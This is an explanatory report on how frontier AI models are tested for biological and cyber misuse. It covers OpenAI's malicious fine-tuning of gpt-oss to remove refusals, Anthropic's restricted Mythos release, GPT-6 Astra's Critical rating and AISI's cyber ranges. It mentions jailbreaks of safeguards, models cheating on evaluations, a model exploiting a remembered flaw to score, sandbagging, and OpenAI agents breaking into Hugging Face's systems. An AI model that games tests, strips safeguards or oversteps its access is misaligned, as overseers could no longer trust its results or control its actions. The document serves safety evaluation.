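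Parry and colleagues tried to connect the trial to real harm by asking their forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. The forecasters said their median estimate would have risen to 0.7% if, in a hypothetical repeat of the trial, 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group had completed the core tasks. They treated laboratory success as relevant to the risk, but expected the risk to rise much less than the success rate. These estimates are judgements, and many of the forecasters had been wrong about the trial.

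The control group had no AI, so the trial measured the combined effect of several companies' models. A developer deciding whether to release one new model might instead want to know what it adds to the models people already have. Measuring that would require a third group with only the older models, and this baseline would rise with each release.

### Trials and the pace of releases

The practical objection to requiring such trials is that they take too long to inform release decisions. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year, and the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

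The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a question set on each new model, at least until the set saturates. According to METR, cost is a smaller obstacle to trials than finding people who can run them well. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work may be dangerous.

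METR's essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every release. If a trial found that a certain score on a written test corresponded to little benefit in the laboratory, developers could interpret that score with more confidence until the next trial. Reviewers in late 2026 were still relying on the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025. Forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but this was before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure might come from errors that newer models avoid.

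Simulated tests are faster than laboratory trials, and a developer can run them before releasing a model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. A test like this can show whether a model makes sound decisions through a long piece of work, but it leaves out practical problems such as contaminated cells and beginners misreading the instructions.

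METR's essay also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. Under this plan, a developer might release a model, learn from a later trial that it helps novices more than expected, and then tighten its safeguards. The public would face a higher risk in the meantime, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the wait is short. The plan does not work for releases the developer cannot reverse.

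## OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss before publishing its weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) after publishing them. Anyone can download the files, copy them and run them privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, or train it on a dangerous subject until it is more capable than the version the developer tested.

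OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The developers of other open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the 20% that experts had achieved.

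### Imitating a well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do substantial further training on a finished one. They used OpenAI's own training software to simulate the attacker.

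OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI then trained it separately for each of two domains.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and internal collections, some built with outside experts. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had another model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

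To improve gpt-oss's ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking challenges. The model could use a command line and a browser, but OpenAI blocked sites containing the solutions. OpenAI did not try to improve the model's ability to automate AI research, because the model was far from the company's threshold and OpenAI thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

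OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss's results with those of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both domains. It also tested three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### The results and the decision

Retraining substantially raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing.

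| Biology test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
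| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Significantly better |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three tests. On four more tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same score as o3, and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Retraining had no refusals to remove, because the ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising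 approaches too soon.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would risk discovery.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. The company also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and it published the weights on 5 August. If the retrained model had reached High, release would have been very hard to justify, because users could have removed most of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level.

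### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on an early draft of the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline (METR, 2025). A model's performance on this test therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would rate the model High. In response to the reviews, OpenAI added the training data on faulty protocols and introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. It also reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

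OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for a High rating, though METR had also marked this as urgent. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Readers can therefore see that the retrained model was roughly as capable as o3, but not how far below High either model was. The gap may have been small, since METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High only a month before releasing gpt-oss.

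The review was also narrow, since OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

### How close the imitation comes

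Retraining narrows the elicitation gap more than better prompts could, because real attackers can also retrain an open model. It also makes sandbagging harder, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. OpenAI was probably better equipped in some respects than most attackers would be. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data they used.

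In other respects, OpenAI's researchers may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself. They also did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

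Wallace and colleagues had some evidence that restoring biology text would not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. But this evidence is indirect, and the imagined attacker could probably have paid for a direct test. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is within the range of the attacker's assumed budget.

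The imagined attacker could also build on someone else's retraining. METR points out that a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which others could then develop further. OpenAI left this possibility outside the review's scope.

The test also used the methods of 2025, but the weights will remain available as methods improve. The computing budget alone can make a large difference. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and tasks that take about 10.5 hours when given ten million. A developer that discovers something like this about a closed model can tighten access, but with an open model it can only warn people.

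### Comparing a release with what is already available

OpenAI's second argument for release was that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open models. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm. It also denies other people the benefits of open models, which they can run privately and adapt to their own work.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably erred on the side of caution by overstating gpt-oss's lead. But they judged added risk only by test scores, and they acknowledge that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

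The comparison also depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the tests, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the retrained model in biology. These releases lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself had not changed.

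The same thing can happen with every later release. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, no single release looks like a large step, but fifteen in a row would double the ability available to attackers (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit, but it can stop the gradual rise only if OpenAI applies it consistently and other developers accept a similar one. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applies it consistently without knowing the criteria.

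### The open models of 2026

Open models have since become much better at hacking. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shortly before the Beijing company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. It achieved no full exploit on 41 other tasks, whereas leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder. Moonshot then released the weights.

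Most public tests of the year's open models have not included anything like OpenAI's retraining. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that summer, it made no special effort to draw out their full capabilities and said it had probably slightly underestimated them. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again. A skilled attacker could therefore do at least as well with these models as AISI did.

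Moonshot took a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training and said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) credits the company with being frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. He also notes that it published this account in a launch post instead of a technical report, before outsiders had the weights.

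Such a reduction may not last, because users can train the missing skills back in. Moonshot also kept the model's general coding ability, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one coding test, by 65.7% to 58.2%. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggested that a lack of general skills like coding can limit a model's hacking more than a lack of specialised knowledge does. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match a closed Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges. Retraining K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks would show how much of Moonshot's reduction survives.

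No comparable retraining test of Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo was widely known by early December, though either company may have run one privately. Stronger models released for download raise the baseline for judging the risk a new one adds, as the coding results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo illustrate. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3%, Ergo 46.2% and Mistral Large 4 30.1%. If hacking ability follows the same order, Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little to what attackers can already download. On Amazon's own software tasks, however, Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4% to 58.6%, so the argument depends on which test best predicts misuse.

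Open models still trail closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability may be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind in early December.

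Even a model half a year behind can do damage. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. If open models stay six to seven months behind, they will match the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027.

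## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

A company that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses the model and change that choice later, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and limited access to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with classifiers to stop people using it for hacking. Between the two releases, OpenAI made a model with similar test scores generally available.

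### A decision outside the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). Under the policy, the company assessed the risks from known and novel biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The policy assessment did not cover cyberattacks, so Anthropic reported its cyber tests in a separate chapter, and it restricted the model because of the results.

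Anthropic could therefore act on a danger that its policy did not cover, but it had published no threshold for when such a restriction should begin or end. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less capable Opus model, but did not specify how well they would have to work. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, sets thresholds for cyberattack capabilities and ties safeguards to them.

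### Anthropic's own results

Most of the standard tests were too easy to show the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. The model solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts. Anthropic considered the test saturated.

CyberGym, a larger test, measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on the first try in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. With so many tasks, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, uses 74% for Opus 4.6, in line with a note in a later Anthropic system card. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague,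 so models have less room to improve than their scores suggest.

Anthropic also built a test from flaws in an old version of Firefox. In each of 250 trials, the model had to turn known crashes into a working exploit, without some of the defences that protect a real browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at similar work, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. But almost all its successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials provide much less evidence than 250 unrelated tasks would. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 could exploit only one.

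Anthropic put more weight on results from real software. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers fixed the examples that Anthropic described, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. But a list of discoveries does not give a success rate or show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with as much money and time.

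### The UK institute's tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release on two cyber ranges and on "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a target to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Those tasks test one skill at a time. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, requires a model to complete 32 linked steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

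Mythos Preview could carry out the whole operation, but not reliably, and its results varied widely around the average of 22 steps. Its ten attempts totaled 220 steps, and the three complete runs accounted for 96 of them. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

Claude Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that connect to the equipment, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part.

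Both ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The tests also assumed that the attacker already had access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to add defences to its tests, and later built a hardened range called Zero Energy.

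A high score can also mislead if the model cheated, because a model that finds a way around a task may not have the skill the task was meant to test. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Why more computing raised the score

AISI allowed each run on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. A long operation uses tokens for planning, reading results and recovering from mistakes. Older models gained little from more tokens because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from an error.

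In earlier experiments with the security company Irregular, AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If s(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, and k is the gain from each doubling, then

s(B) = s(B₀) + k · log₂(B/B₀)

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 35%, the same gain as going from 2 million to 4 million. The pattern must end before the success rate passes 100%, but it may continue well past any budget that testers choose.

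A small token budget distorts results most on long tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had stopped at 10 million, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten attempts, and readers might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

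Token budgets also affect estimates of a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising at the budget limit as a lower bound.

An attacker could afford budgets of this size. In the experiments with Irregular, which used models from late 2025 and earlier, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Failed runs add to the total, since an attacker whose model succeeds three times in ten needs about 3.3 runs for each success. Testers spend more because they have to repeat many tasks many times.

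Extra computing does not help with every task. On a set of health questions, models stopped improving within their usual computing budgets. It helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, as it can in much hacking.

### A newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5

AISI's first results came from an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a version saved at a particular point in its training. AISI later received a newer checkpoint and in May published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by which time AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

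| Model tested | Expert-level tasks | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 73%; 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May update | – | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement on "The Last Ones" precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" is firmer evidence, because no earlier model had succeeded on that range.

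Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI. The figures AISI published that month therefore understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was restricting. A test of an early checkpoint can still be useful to a developer, but its results may be out of date by the time the public reads them.

GPT-5.5 reached similar scores within about a month of the Mythos announcement. It led by about three points on expert-level tasks, which was within the margin of error (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's model was generally available. Restricting Mythos would seem to achieve little if anyone could use an equally dangerous model.

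Epoch AI's later comparison weakens that argument. It combined about fifteen cyber tests, including newer ones that still had room for higher scores. On this measure, the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Earlier comparisons had often used the weaker checkpoint, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted the 2.5-million-token limit.

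GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so AISI's scores did not necessarily reflect what the public could do with it, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes. But in six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made the model give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

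### From partners to the public

Anthropic called its partner programme Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

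Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model but did not block requests, because defenders often need the same help as attackers. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, for the partners, had its cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved. Less than three months earlier, it had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind.

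Anthropic supported the change with tests of the safeguards. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers. In a separate bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. AISI, however, made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

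The safeguards had drawbacks. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Soon after the public release, Anthropic suspended both models because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. In October it replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

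### What the restriction bought

Anthropic withheld Mythos-level hacking ability from the general public for about nine weeks, then released it behind classifiers. Competing models limited what this delay could achieve, since GPT-5.5 offered part of the same ability within a month and open models were only months behind.

Defenders did use the time that the restricted release gave them. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a large increase in spending, and older models might have been able to find some of the flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work was in judging how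 serious a flaw was and raising fewer false alarms, which saves maintainers time. Finding a flaw protects users only once the developer has fixed it and they have installed the update.

Nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented. No disaster followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which sceptics took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was probably weaker at exploitation, so its record is poor evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without blocking any requests.

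The Decoder also suggests that Anthropic may have held the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which fits that explanation. The lower price fits Anthropic's own account equally well, that it needed the intervening weeks to build better classifiers. Both reasons may have played a part.

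## GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without having published a threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI had one, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model it placed at the highest level, "Critical". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning that the model might be at that level. By then OpenAI had strong evidence of what Astra could do, so its case for release depended on safeguards and the model's conduct, where the evidence was weaker.

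### From the first warning to release

A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. A model also meets the threshold if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

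On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". OpenAI based the new conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so the warning affected the company's internal work well before release. OpenAI began moving Astra's tests into isolated environments, limiting the model's access to networks and tools, and adding protections for its weights. It monitored everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

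OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get it over the following days. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to other defenders.

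### A perfect score and a leaked test

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. A program checks for 16 signs of progress across five attempts. If the model runs code of its own choosing in any attempt, it gets full marks for that flaw.

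Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. This does not mean that every attempt succeeded. Suppose a model had the same 41% chance of running its own code on each attempt at each flaw, and the attempts were independent. It would still get full marks on all 41 flaws about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.59⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 0.05

A more serious problem was that Astra might have learned about these flaws in training. On one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued a year later, and used that one to get full marks. OpenAI concluded that the results might be artificially high. Remembering old flaws is somewhat useful to an attacker, since many people are slow to update their software, but a model that remembers old flaws may not be able to exploit new ones.

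OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It scored 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a blog post from the technology firm noze.it. The drop from 100% may be partly due to scoring, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running code and doesn't mention credit for partial progress. With only 20 flaws, the score also has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

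While working on this set, Astra found two flaws that the software's developers did not know about and used them in its attacks. It could not have remembered these flaws from its training data.

Leakage was also unlikely in two other tests. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, using 19 programs that the benchmark's developers wrote privately. Astra solved 99.2% of these tasks within four tries, and Sol solved 68.7%. In Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, models attack 22 targets modelled on software the company uses. All but one of the flaws in these targets were unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one.

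### What the experts' tests settled

ExploitBench and its replacement give the model a known flaw in one part of a browser, but the Critical threshold concerns a model that finds unknown flaws by itself and gets past all of a system's protections. To test for this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of a widely used operating system.

The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. In most security research with AI, a person points the agent towards promising parts of the software and stops it from following dead ends. Success with that help would not have shown that Astra could work without human intervention.

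Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws and use one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

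These results avoided the benchmark's main weaknesses. The flaws were new, so they could not have been in Astra's training data, and the targets were real products, so nobody had to guess from a test score how Astra would perform on real software. The experts also noticed the missing defences, which an automatic grader might have overlooked.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. Anthropic still had no firm answer about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons nine months after releasing it. Much of the difference is because cyber capabilities are easier to test. Experts can safely attack a browser in a laboratory and see whether the attack works, but it would be unethical to have a novice try to make a biological weapon.

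The conclusion still required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the experts' assessments covered two. OpenAI withheld the products' names and configurations while their makers fixed the flaws. This protects users but also prevents outsiders from checking how well defended the targets were.

### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular also grouped the results by the difficulty it had predicted for each challenge.

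| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser and a mobile phone. The browser attack was incomplete because Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections for the test. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

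That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. "Hardened" may have meant different things in the two sets of tests, or Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's. OpenAI's experts let it work on the browser for 41 hours in total.

The Elite result is weak evidence of a limit because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model that could solve about a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. The difficulty ratings were also imperfect, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

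Irregular's smaller tasks suggest a clearer weakness in avoiding detection. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but its average success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. An attacker who can break into a network but is often noticed may fail if someone is defending the network.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find. AISI designed this one as a well-secured company network with no deliberate way in, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin,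 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

AISI tested Astra, Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had also rated Critical. It turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

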